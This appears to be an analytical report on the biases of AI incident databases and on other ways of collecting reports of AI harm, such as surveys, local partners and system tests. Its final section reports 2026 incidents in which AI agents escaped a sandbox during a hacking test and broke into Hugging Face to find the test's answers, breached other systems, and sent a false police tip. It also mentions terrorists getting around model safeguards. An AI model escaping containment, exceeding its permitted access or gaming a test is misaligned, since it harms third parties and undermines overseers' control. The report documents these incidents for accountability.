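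The AIID records which outlet published each report, though it has no country field. In Agarwal and Nene's table, the most common sources were the *Guardian* with 143 reports, the *Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94, followed by the *Washington Post*, *Wired*, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC. All eight publish mainly in English. Together they supplied 632 reports, a little under a fifth of the database at the time, so the English skew that Richards and colleagues describe doesn't come only from these outlets.

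By contrast, most people who use ChatGPT on consumer plans now use it in other languages, according to data that OpenAI published in June 2026. This comparison overstates the gap in whose harms are recorded, because an article isn't necessarily in the victim's language. For example, the AIID has an entry on the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where someone used an AI app to make fake nude images of local girls. Stories from outside the English-speaking world can reach the database, but an English-language newsroom usually has to cover them first.

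In May 2024, Tesla was the company most often listed as deployer in the AIID, with 39 incidents, ahead of Facebook (36), Google (28), Amazon (21) and OpenAI (20). Richards and colleagues analysed a later snapshot of 962 incidents and found that 35% involved at least one large technology company as developer or deployer. The share was 68% among incidents where a single organisation was both developer and deployer.

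These figures depend heavily on which companies count as large technology companies. Richards and colleagues chose 16, including Tesla and TikTok. Without the 41 Tesla crashes in their data, the 35% would fall to about 31%. It is also unclear whether 35% is too high or too low. Billions of people use these 16 companies' products every day, so their share of the world's exposure to AI could well exceed 35%. Editors may over-record failures by famous companies relative to obscure ones, but we can't tell from a list of the most frequently named companies.

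### Sectors, workers and children

AIAAIC labels its incidents by sector. In May 2024, media, entertainment, sports and the arts made up 21.3% of them, the car industry 9.5%, politics 8.3%, and banking and financial services 4.4%. Agarwal and Nene conclude that the databases under-represent critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity supply. They also acknowledge that AI incidents may be less frequent there, and without a benchmark their table can't distinguish under-representation from a lower incident rate.

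Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID for harm to American workers. AIM has a label for affected workers, and a search for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched the articles for terms such as "firing", "hiring" and "worker death". About 126 incidents matched, and Ledford judged 57 of them to concern AI's effects on labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, because many of the others were about things such as legal settlements.

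The two searches counted different things, so finding 600 worker incidents in AIM and 57 in the AIID doesn't show that AIM covers workers ten times as well. AIM's count includes many predictions, with 35% of the worker incidents marked as future threats, compared with 25% of incidents in the database as a whole. In the arts and entertainment, 70% of the worker incidents were future threats. Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. The AIID search covered every year but could miss harms described in words other than the search terms, so 57 is probably an undercount even of what the AIID contains.

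Ledford suspects that entertainment is over-represented, partly because the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage. Employment by sector would be an obvious but imperfect benchmark, since a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software may have far more exposure to AI than a stagehand.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combined 1,143 incidents involving children from AIM with 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID, so about 86% of the incidents had passed through AIM's automated filters. The AIID may contain more than 47 such incidents, because the researchers removed duplicates between the databases.

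The researchers recorded at most one main harm to the child per incident. Harm to dignity and identity was the most common, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409, loss of autonomy with 135 and physical harm with 85. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. The researchers present this as a ranking of what surfaces in public rather than of what happens to children. They didn't record countries, so their data can't be used to identify which countries' children are missing from it. Surveys of young people would be a useful benchmark for the harms they recognise, but probably a poor one for subtle persuasion.

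Richards and colleagues sorted the AIID's victims into broader groups. Members of the public harmed during ordinary civic life appeared in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. The groups overlap; for example, a pupil harmed at school counts as both vulnerable and a member of the public. There is no outside figure for how AI harm in general divides among these groups, so the audit of victims stops at the second step.

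The topics in the news also change. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorted AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracked whether each theme's share of coverage was rising, falling or intermittent. Shares can mislead because one theme's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls. If privacy reports rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,600, their share would halve even though their number grew by 60%.

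The amount of news coverage per event can also change. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study which found that news coverage of each fatal aviation accident grew between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became rarer. Similarly, a theme may grow in AIM because interest in a harm has increased, rather than because the harm has become more common.

### Comparing a database with a near-complete list

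A stronger test is to take a nearly complete list of cases of some harm and calculate the proportion that appear in a database. This proportion directly estimates the inclusion probability, without needing to know how many people use AI or how dangerous it is.

The record of published investigations is incomplete even in aviation, the model for the AIID. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a paper presented at the assembly of the UN's aviation agency. Of the 269 commercial accidents the paper took from an airline-industry list covering 2018 to 2023, only 57% had a published final report. The paper attributed this to a lack of investigators and other resources in some countries, and to uneven compliance with the international rules. Because the list names each accident, a researcher can see which countries' reports are missing as well as how many.

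The closest published test for AI concerns financial markets. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors attributed to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 appeared in the AIID, AIAAIC, *Where in the World is AI?* or the AI Vulnerability Database.

None of the 20 cases appeared in the four databases, so a regulator can evidently publish a case without any of the four recording it. The inclusion probability may nevertheless be above zero. If databases recorded 14% of such cases, a random sample of 20 would contain no recorded cases about 5% of the time. The 20 cases came from a targeted search, so they are neither a random sample nor a near-complete list. The AI Vulnerability Database catalogues weaknesses in AI systems rather than harmful events, and AIM wasn't among the four. Some absences may also reflect scope, because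 many trading algorithms follow fixed rules that an editor might not consider AI. The result still fits poorly with the expectation that harms in regulated sectors are more likely to be recorded, since finance is among the most heavily regulated sectors.

Two other lists would make better tests. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and journalists and lawyers have documented wrongful arrests that followed mistaken face-recognition matches. No published study seems to have matched either list against an incident database.

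Such a study would first remove any case that falls outside the database's definition, such as a crash that the automated system had no part in. It would then match the remaining cases by date, place and company, with a person checking the doubtful matches. The results would be most useful if reported separately for each kind of case. In an invented example, a list has 400 crashes, 40 of which caused serious injuries, and the database holds 20 of those 40 but only 18 of the other 360. The overall inclusion probability of 9.5% hides a tenfold difference between serious crashes (50%) and the rest (5%). A real study could make the same comparison between states, companies or times of day.

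The result would apply only to the harm on the list. Crashes are sudden, and a car's sensors can record them, so a high inclusion probability for crashes would be weak evidence about the inclusion probability for loan refusals. Many documented wrongful arrests are known only through a lawsuit or a news investigation, so they have already passed the filters for detection, attribution and disclosure. A database might include 90% of these documented cases and still miss most wrongful arrests, if most of the people arrested never learned that software had identified them.

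### The defence of unrepresentative data

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID is neither complete nor representative, but argue that it remains valuable for studying what happens after an AI system fails. The entry on fake nude images at the school in Westfield has 21 reports of responses, detailed enough to show what parents, the school, the police and legislators each did. Two other entries describe how the Detroit police changed their use of face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. From these cases, researchers can learn how a victim obtained redress or why an institution changed its rules, without knowing how common such cases are.

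The defence is weaker when researchers compare groups of incidents within the database. Both the developer and the deployer were unknown in 29% of the 48 incidents with recorded responses, about three times the share in the whole AIID. Richards and colleagues suggest that other people, such as parents and legislators, mobilised partly because there was nobody to hold responsible. But public outcry also helps an incident get into the news, and so into the database.

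Suppose two kinds of harm each happen 1,000 times and each provokes an outcry in 100 cases. Journalists cover half the cases of the first kind, whether or not there is an outcry. They cover half of the second kind's cases with an outcry, but only 1% of those without. A database built from this coverage would have 500 entries of the first kind, 10% of them with an outcry, and 59 of the second kind, 85% of them with an outcry. The second harm would look far more likely to provoke an outcry, although the true rate is 10% for both. Richards and colleagues limit this problem by comparing similar incidents and making no claims about AI incidents in general, but incidents that look similar in the database may still have been selected in different ways.

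The AIID's maintainers and users mostly don't present it as representative. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) state in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a study on the AIID's blog, that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database. MIT, which runs a tracker that classifies the AIID's incidents by risk and severity, tells readers to treat the patterns as indicative and to validate them with further analysis. The OECD's working paper makes a stronger claim, that media-reported incidents offer "valuable insights into the types, frequency, and impact of AI-related harms". The African figures alone are reason to doubt this claim about frequency.

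Policy recommendations can also rely on incident counts despite caveats about the data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns about slow harms, but bases three of its five policy priorities partly on how often harms or failures appear in its data. A government that divided its child-safety budget in proportion to the incident counts would spend more than five times as much on sexualised images and exploitation as on compulsive use. The counts can't justify that division, though it might be right.

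## Collecting reports where the press seldom looks

Databases miss many harms because no journalist wrote about them, so those harms have to be collected in other ways. Orembo argues that the need is greatest where institutions are weak. International safety work concentrates on what models can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. Many harms in Africa come instead from deployment, which includes how an institution uses a system and whether the people affected can challenge it. A medical translation model may pass every safety test and still fail in a language that nobody tested. Transparency reports and voluntary commitments help when courts, data protection authorities and the press act on what companies disclose. Where those institutions are weak, disclosure may change nothing, and Orembo concludes that deployment risks remain "systematically under-measured".

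Orembo supports this with examples and points out how few countries of the Global South take part in testing. That is a good reason to look for such harms, but it doesn't show how common they are. Search methods range from reading local newspapers, which one person can do in an afternoon, to testing a deployed system, which can take most of a year. Each method has its own bias, so a database gains most from combining sources with different biases.

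### Regional and non-English news

The cheapest method is to read more newspapers. This finds more of the published articles and costs little beyond an editor's time and translation software. Search terms matter a great deal, because a local reporter may never write "AI" or "algorithm". In Kenya, for example, a machine-learning model sets what people outside formal employment pay for public health insurance, but officials call it the "Means Testing Instrument". An editor who searches for that name, or for the Social Health Authority that runs it, could find complaints that a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss.

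Regional searches still find only published reports, and they favour countries with a free press and languages that translation software handles well. One sign of this bias is a jump in entries from a country just after the editors add one of its newspapers. Another is that the new entries describe the same deepfakes and car crashes as the English-language ones. To spot either, editors need a log of the outlet, language and date of every search, including those that found nothing.

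### Partnerships with local organisations

Fact-checkers, unions, legal aid offices and digital rights groups often hear about a harm before any journalist does. In India, the Misinformation Combat Alliance set up a Deepfakes Analysis Unit, and anyone can forward a suspicious recording to it on WhatsApp. According to DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India*, the service was to support English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu at launch. The unit works with 12 media organisations that translate material and advise on regional trends, according to its own account, published by the World Economic Forum (2024). ElevenLabs, whose software generates synthetic voices, banned several users after the unit alerted it.

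The unit mainly helps with attribution, because its staff assess whether a recording contains AI-generated material. But people forward only recordings they have seen and doubt, and someone who is refused a loan has nothing to forward. A database that relies heavily on fact-checkers will therefore fill up with deepfakes. This may have happened with the AIID's African entries, most of which concern deepfakes, scams and similar harms. Iradukunda suggests that these harms are easier to discover, but the AIID's editors also scan African fact-checking services, which specialise in them.

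Other partners would report different harms. A legal aid office sees people whose benefits have stopped, and a drivers' union hears from members whose accounts an app has suspended. These partnerships mainly require staff time on both sides to agree on definitions, train the people who record cases and answer their questions for years afterwards. Each organisation's mission also biases what it records. A union will probably record a wrongful suspension more reliably than a passenger's complaint about a driver.

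The clearest evidence that partners change what a database records comes from conflict monitoring. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which records political violence around the world, ran a pilot on Syria in mid-2017 with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch research organisation. *Reliable data on the Syrian conflict by design* (de Bruijne and Raleigh, 2017) explains that researchers chose three separate weeks of the war between December 2014 and January 2016 and gathered what local monitors, a state news agency and other sources had recorded, along with the results of a standard search of the LexisNexis news archive. Putting everything into a common format gave 4,590 records. Merging records of the same event left 2,456 events.

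| Source | Events | Places covered | Places no other source covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 1,359 | 504 | 205 |
| Sham News | 1,222 | 468 | 161 |
| Carter Center | 934 | 386 | 0 |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | 444 | 201 | 49 |
| LexisNexis news archive | 151 | 85 | 16 |

The news archive held about 6% of the merged events and gave a different picture of the war, focusing on the fight against jihadist groups and including many air strikes by the American-led coalition. De Bruijne and Raleigh attribute this focus to Western outlets writing for readers at home. The Syrian Network for Human Rights recorded far more deliberate violence against civilians than the three largest contributors, and identified 28 armed groups and other actors that no other source named.

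Local sources were biased too. Sham News, which favoured the rebel Free Syrian Army, recorded less violence against civilians by that army's troops, while the state news agency reported far more government victories than any other source. The researchers could see these biases because they had sources on both sides. Even with all the sources combined, de Bruijne and Raleigh suspected that many events in Raqqa and Al-Hasakeh were still missing from the record.

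The Carter Center added no new places because it took most of its information from the Syrian Observatory, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation that an event happened. De Bruijne and Raleigh treat a large overlap between sources as a sign of unbiased data, which is reasonable only if the sources collect independently and don't all miss the same events. The pilot showed that partners change what a database contains, but it had no complete list of events to compare with, so it couldn't show how closely the result matched what happened.

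De Bruijne and Raleigh advised against adding every available source, because combining sources uncritically can increase bias. They used the Syrian Observatory as a baseline and filled particular gaps with other sources, such as the Syrian Network to cover violence against civilians and the monitoring group Airwars to cover air strikes by unidentified forces. The editors of an AI incident database could do the same with news as their baseline. If they had few entries on welfare decisions, they would look for a legal aid partner before another fact-checker.

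### Complaint lines and voice messages

A complaint line lets people who have no organisation supporting them report a harm without first having to interest a journalist. Written forms exclude many of these people. Video Volunteers' *Where Do Grievances Go?* (2025), a report on Indian complaint platforms, describes marginalised communities that already face barriers of language, paperwork and digital literacy.

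Voice systems remove some of these barriers. Mobile Vaani, run by the Indian social enterprise Gram Vaani, works on the most basic phone. A user rings and hangs up, the system calls back for free, and the user presses one of three number keys to listen to recordings or leave one. *Gram Vaani* (2024), a case study by the mobile industry association GSMA, reports more than a million users in 12 languages, including Desiya, which has only about 230,000 speakers. Automatic transcription is available only in Hindi, and Gram Vaani puts its accuracy at 70%, so moderators who speak each language review what people say.

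Running such a line well takes many people. *ICT-Enabled Grievance Redressal in Central India* (Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) describes a government helpline in the state of Madhya Pradesh that employed 300 operators in two shifts. The line also has to stay open, because Gram Vaani found that people come to trust a channel they are used to and lose interest in one that goes quiet. However, people interviewed for the GSMA study said that donors prefer short projects.

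Complaints to a voice line over-represent people who know about the line, own a phone and feel entitled to speak. TARSHI, an Indian organisation that works on sexuality and rights, reports that women often record responses to Mobile Vaani's campaigns for women but seldom use the service to raise local grievances, possibly because villagers regard public affairs as men's business. A voice line also excludes many deaf people. The people running a line can find such gaps by comparing its callers with everyone the system affects. If women are 60% of benefit claimants and 20% of callers, the line is probably missing many harms to women.

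Helpline operators add a bias by deciding which calls count. In Madhya Pradesh they turned away callers whose electricity had been off for half an hour and told them to wait a day or two. Once an official had responded to a complaint, an operator rang the caller, and if the caller didn't answer after several attempts, the helpline classified the complaint as successfully resolved. When Marathe and colleagues tried to phone 44 complainants, eight answered. Anyone using the helpline's records would need to separate satisfied callers from unreachable ones.

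Another problem with a phone line for AI harm is that callers may not know AI was involved. Operators should therefore ask what was decided, who sent the decision and what reason they gave, then leave a specialist to find out whether a model made it. Police may already hold many complaints of this kind. Whitehead (2026), in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime*, cites INTERPOL's figure for the share of reported cybercrime in Africa that AI enables. The figure excludes unreported crimes and depends on how police judge whether AI played a part.

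### Interviews with affected workers and claimants

Interviews can uncover harms that nobody thought to include on a complaint form. For The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), reporters spoke to a woman called Grace about Kenya's health insurance. She described critically ill people who went without treatment because they couldn't pay the amount the system had set. Interviews with insiders can also explain why a system fails, which helps with attribution.

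David Khaoya, one of the first people to work on the Kenyan system, told Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues that the formula was bound to overestimate the incomes of the poorest and underestimate those of the richest. He said the government gave priority to assessing wealthy people correctly, even if that meant overcharging poor ones. A rich person whose premium was too low would never report it, whereas a poor person whose premium was too high had a reason to contest it. A complaint line for this system would therefore receive reports of overcharging and almost none of undercharging, even if the two were equally common.

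Interviews cost a lot per person because they need skilled interviewers, interpreters and time to build trust. They also depend on who makes the introductions. A charity will tend to suggest the clients it knows best, or those with the most striking stories. The make-up of the group can reveal this bias. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and its partners interviewed about 100 young people who had been sexually abused with the help of digital technology, and that 90 of them were women or girls. Abusers target boys too, according to the study, so the interviews may reveal much less about boys' experiences. Interviewers can reduce the bias by finding people through several unconnected routes and by talking to some who used the same system without trouble. Even then, interviews can't show how common a harm is.

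### Household surveys

A survey of randomly chosen people can show how common a harm is, because the researchers know how many people they asked and don't have to wait for victims to come forward. UNICEF Innocenti drew on surveys of about 21,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries, and found that less than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse had reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. In more than four in ten cases, the child had told nobody. Most of this abuse may not have involved AI, but children have the same reasons to keep quiet about a deepfake.

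UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) draws on a survey of about 1,000 children in each of 11 countries and estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,331 incidents from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID, covering every kind of harm to children. Even if all of these incidents concerned deepfakes, each would have to involve about 900 children to match UNICEF's estimate, even though the databases cover more countries and more years than the survey. Complaint channels can still be useful. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* describes a British service where children can report such images directly, and hundreds of them have said that the images were fake or manipulated.

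In some of the 11 countries, 1 in 25 children (4%) reported a deepfake. For a simple random sample of 1,000 children, the margin of error on that figure is about 1.2 percentage points. It would be wider if the interviewers visited several homes in the same neighbourhood, as they usually do to save on travel, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

An invented example shows how a survey can correct the figures from a complaint line. In a region with 50,000 welfare claimants, software stops payments that it flags as suspicious. Of these claimants, 30,000 speak the official language and 20,000 speak a regional one. In a year, 150 people each make a valid complaint to the line about wrongly stopped payments. Researchers then interview 1,000 randomly chosen claimants and check their letters and bank records.

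| | Official language | Regional language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Valid complaints | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Claimants surveyed | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly stopped payments found in the survey | 24 (4%) | 36 (9%) | 60 (6%) |
| Estimated number of claimants harmed | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* suffered the harm, the usual 95% margin of error is:

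**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

With *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 1,000, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate is 6%, with a range of 4.5% to 7.5%, or about 2,250 to 3,750 of the 50,000 claimants. If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure. The 150 people who contacted the complaint line make up between 4% and 7% of the estimated number harmed.

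The survey also suggests that speakers of the official language are only 40% of the victims, although they made 96% of the complaints. The harm rate is 5 percentage points higher among speakers of the regional language, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. About 1 in 8 harmed speakers of the official language complained, compared with 1 in 300 harmed speakers of the regional language. The agency should probably start by hiring operators who speak the regional language.

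The margin of error covers only random sampling error. If people who lost their payments had to move away, the interviewers would miss them and the estimate would be too low. Researchers can check for this by comparing the people they reached with the full list of claimants. Shame can also keep people from reporting what happened, particularly in surveys about sexual abuse. One way to detect this is to have a random half of the sample answer privately on a tablet while the other half answer aloud. If the private answers include more reports of abuse, people are probably holding back in front of the interviewer.

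Surveys are expensive, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many interviews. They also tend to miss rare harms. If a system wrongly stopped the payments of 1 claimant in 10,000, a survey of 1,000 claimants would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. And people can't report a harm they don't know about, such as a deepfake they have never seen.

### Testing the system itself

A direct test of a system can detect harm that its victims can't see. Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* describes an investigation of more than ten months with Africa Uncensored and the *Guardian*. The Kenyan system predicts a household's income from 43 facts about it, such as the material of its roof, and charges 2.75% of that estimate. The Social Health Authority ignored a request for the details until the reporters complained to the national ombudsman. It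 then disclosed the formula and the 43 variables, but not their weights.

The reporters rebuilt the model from the government's 2021 survey of 17,000 households, which the authority said it had used to train the original. They fitted separate formulas for towns and the countryside on 80% of the households, then predicted consumption for the other 20%. Consumption is the value of what a household uses, and it stands in for income here. Compared with the survey's figures, the model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right. Under the model, one elderly farming couple who sometimes skipped meals would have owed more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they owned a radio and had a covered toilet.

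According to Citizen Digital's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, the authority defended its system by saying that 92% of households in the informal sector were assessed at 850 shillings a month or less. That figure does not show whether the amounts are right. A household that should pay 300 shillings but is charged 800 would be among the 92%.

The test has weaknesses too. The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, and applicants may answer an online form differently from how they would answer a survey interviewer. Reporters could check for both problems by comparing real premium notices with the rebuilt model's results. Public systems will also probably be over-represented among those that outsiders have tested, because the Kenyan authority had to answer an access-to-information request, but a private lender might not have to.

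Testing a chatbot can be much cheaper. Testers can ask it the same medical questions in several languages and have fluent speakers grade the answers. The questions should come from the place where people use the system. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that tests designed in one setting can mislead in another, and that testing only a model's answers misses the local infrastructure and social norms around it. They recommend open tools and tiered tests for organisations with little money.

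A test measures error rates rather than recording events, so the AIID's editors would probably file the Kenyan results as an issue unless someone could connect them to particular people. Grace's account points to such people, which is a good reason to combine tests with interviews.

### Sentinel sites

A collector who can't cover a whole country can watch a few places closely, known as sentinel sites. Public health agencies do this with influenza by asking selected clinics to report every patient with certain symptoms. For AI harm, the sites might be two legal aid offices, a hospital and a union branch. Staff at each site would ask every visitor the same questions and record all the answers, including those from people who report no trouble. Because they would know how many people they had asked, they could calculate the rate of reported harm among visitors, which isn't possible with scattered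 complaints.

Suppose six legal aid offices ask every client whether a welfare payment has stopped without a stated reason. In spring, 45 of 1,500 clients (3%) say yes, and in autumn 90 of 1,500 (6%) do. Since staff asked everyone the same question both times, a change in their effort is unlikely to explain the increase. News coverage could still have brought more affected people to the offices. To check, staff can see whether the rate also rose among clients who came about something unrelated, such as a divorce.

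Sentinel sites remove the obstacles to recording and disclosure for the people who pass through them, but they require steady work by trained staff in a handful of places. The sites should differ in language, wealth and internet access, and at least one should be in a place with few or no entries in the database. Their main bias is that organisations able to do this work are rarely typical. An agency may also treat people better at an office it knows is being watched. Occasional surveys elsewhere can reveal both problems, and until these are done, nobody should multiply a sentinel site's rate by the national population.

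### Cost and duplicated effort

A small database can't afford all of these methods and should choose among them. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, advise collectors who lack the resources for their plans to narrow their goals. Two sentinel sites that run for five years would probably be more useful than a national complaint line that closes after one. Methods also differ in how their cost grows with the number of people they cover. Interviewing twice as many people costs about twice as much, but a single test of the Kenyan model is relevant to the premiums of millions.

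Iradukunda gives other countries a reason to share the cost. She argues that African researchers, journalists, civil society groups and governments are best placed to detect harms as they occur, and that what they find can protect people elsewhere. In July 2026 a report described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and design weapons, after getting around the models' safeguards. The same products are available to terrorists on other continents. People outside Africa could also use African languages to get around safeguards that work less well in them.

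This case is strongest for products sold worldwide, but findings about a national welfare system can also apply in other countries. Lighthouse Reports notes that more than half a dozen countries, including Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda, have used models of the Kenyan type.

The objection about duplicated effort is partly right. In the Syrian pilot, the four largest contributors together made about 1,350 reports a week, covering only about 700 different events. Repeated reports from independent sources help confirm an event and, with the right statistics, help estimate how many events all the sources missed. If one source copies another, coding both is mostly a waste of money. Partners can check whether their sources are independent by comparing a few weeks of records before they agree to work together.

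Agarwal and Nene want UN organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, to help countries agree on standard protocols for reporting AI incidents, and to make including developing countries a priority. They found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six data fields in common. More shared fields would make it easier to spot duplicates and combine lists.

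But people can't use a protocol to report harms they haven't noticed, and governments might not welcome reports about their own systems. The Kenyan authority, for instance, disclosed its formula only after the ombudsman ordered it to respond. A UN-led scheme would therefore need to accept reports directly from civil society. Orembo prefers a regional safety institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce expertise and involve the civil society groups that often encounter these harms first.

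### Consent, safety and the choice not to publish

People who report a harm may depend on the institution that caused it. A claimant could lose a payment or a driver could lose work, so collectors have to plan for retaliation before they start asking questions. Carelessness with data can endanger these people as much as malice. The helpline in Madhya Pradesh didn't publish complaints, but its website showed the complainant's name, address and phone number to anyone who entered a complaint number. Marathe and colleagues downloaded 17,490 complaints before the server stopped responding, and an official with a grudge might have done the same.

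Consent should cover each use separately. Someone may agree to let an interviewer take notes and a lawyer read them, but not to let a database publish them. The interviewer should explain in the person's own language who will see the account, what could go wrong and, above all, that publication is hard to undo. Agarwal and Nene note that the AIID offers weekly copies of its data for anyone to download. Deleting an entry doesn't delete those copies. It would therefore be misleading to promise that people can withdraw at any time, and the interviewer should instead give them a deadline for withdrawing before publication.

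Some children interviewed by UNICEF's partners had kept quiet because they feared losing their devices, so always requiring a parent's approval first could silence such children. A collector who wants to hear from children should work with a child protection service that can judge when it is safe to involve the family.

Removing a name often isn't enough to make a report anonymous. "A teacher at the only secondary school in the district" may identify one person. Editors can replace the district with a larger region and the exact date with a season, and keep contact details in a separate, encrypted file that few people can open. Partner organisations may need protection too. ACLED lists some of its partners only as an "undisclosed source". Readers can't judge such a source themselves, so they have to rely on the checks ACLED makes beforehand. According to ACLED's *Local networks*, these include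 vetting each new organisation and working with it on security and methods.

If publishing the details would expose a victim or teach people how to get round a model's safeguards, the editors can keep the full record private and add the case to a regional total. Frase and Dixon suggest giving the public summaries and trends while regulators and auditors see the analysis of individual incidents. Withholding records also creates bias, because the most dangerous places will have the fewest public entries. Publishing the number of withheld cases would reveal this bias, provided the region is large enough that the number doesn't identify anyone.

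The last objection is that researchers take painful testimony and give nothing back. Researchers can meet part of this objection by offering practical help. *Findings from a Civil Society Mediated and Technology Assisted Grievance Redressal Model* (2017) reports that complaints to government helplines in rural India often brought inadequate results unless experienced members of civil society followed them up in person with local officials. CGNet Swara, an independent voice service that Marathe and colleagues compared with the state helpline, publishes callers' complaints and has volunteers take them to officials. Callers found that publicity gave them leverage, but it could endanger other callers, so each caller should decide whether their complaint is published.

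Local organisations also deserve something in return. ACLED offers its partners training, data and grants. An AI incident database with less money could at least credit its partners, unless they prefer to stay anonymous, and share its findings with them in a language they use. If it pays for interviews, it should pay people the same whether or not they describe a harm, since a fee for each harm would reward people for inventing them.

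## Getting reports from companies and public bodies

People harmed by an AI system can describe what happened to them, but the company or agency that ran it usually holds the records that explain why. These organisations seldom report incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 AI privacy and ethics incidents, found that both developers and users of AI report too little.

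### Liability as a reason for silence

According to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the main obstacle for companies is that a written account of harm can become evidence against whoever wrote it. Someone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and their lawyers can demand the company's internal documents. A frank report on what failed and how long the engineers had known would help their case. The people who best understand a failure therefore have a reason not to write about it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

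Companies keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without calling anything a harm. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing about the incidents, and an injured person might find it harder to prove what the company had known.

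Public bodies can be just as reluctant as companies to have incidents reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them. Other regulators collect reports and keep them private. Banks, for example, often have to report operational failures to their regulators, but the details rarely become public.

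McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Collecting reports of harms that could cost powerful companies money in court is politically much harder. McGregor would have governments label the early data clearly as security data and broaden the collection once they have the staff and experience. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting.

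Starting with security incidents is politically sensible, but it would worsen the existing bias until other kinds of incidents were added. For example, a government database would include a hacked chatbot but not a loan wrongly refused by an AI system.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

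Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried it out. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. The first public report came from the victim, a technology company with the skill to recognise what had happened. A small business might not have noticed the intrusion, or might have blamed it on an ordinary criminal.

OpenAI published its own account and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

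Other incidents that year came out late for different reasons. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian health service's statistics portal, waited a month, and then told the government by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

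In another case, the delay was mostly in detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A law that gives companies a deadline after discovery could have shortened the Australian delay, but it would have done little to shorten this one and might even give companies a reason to look less carefully.

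KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and other developers didn't mean they had avoided such incidents. By the end of November, incidents at Google and Meta had become public.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

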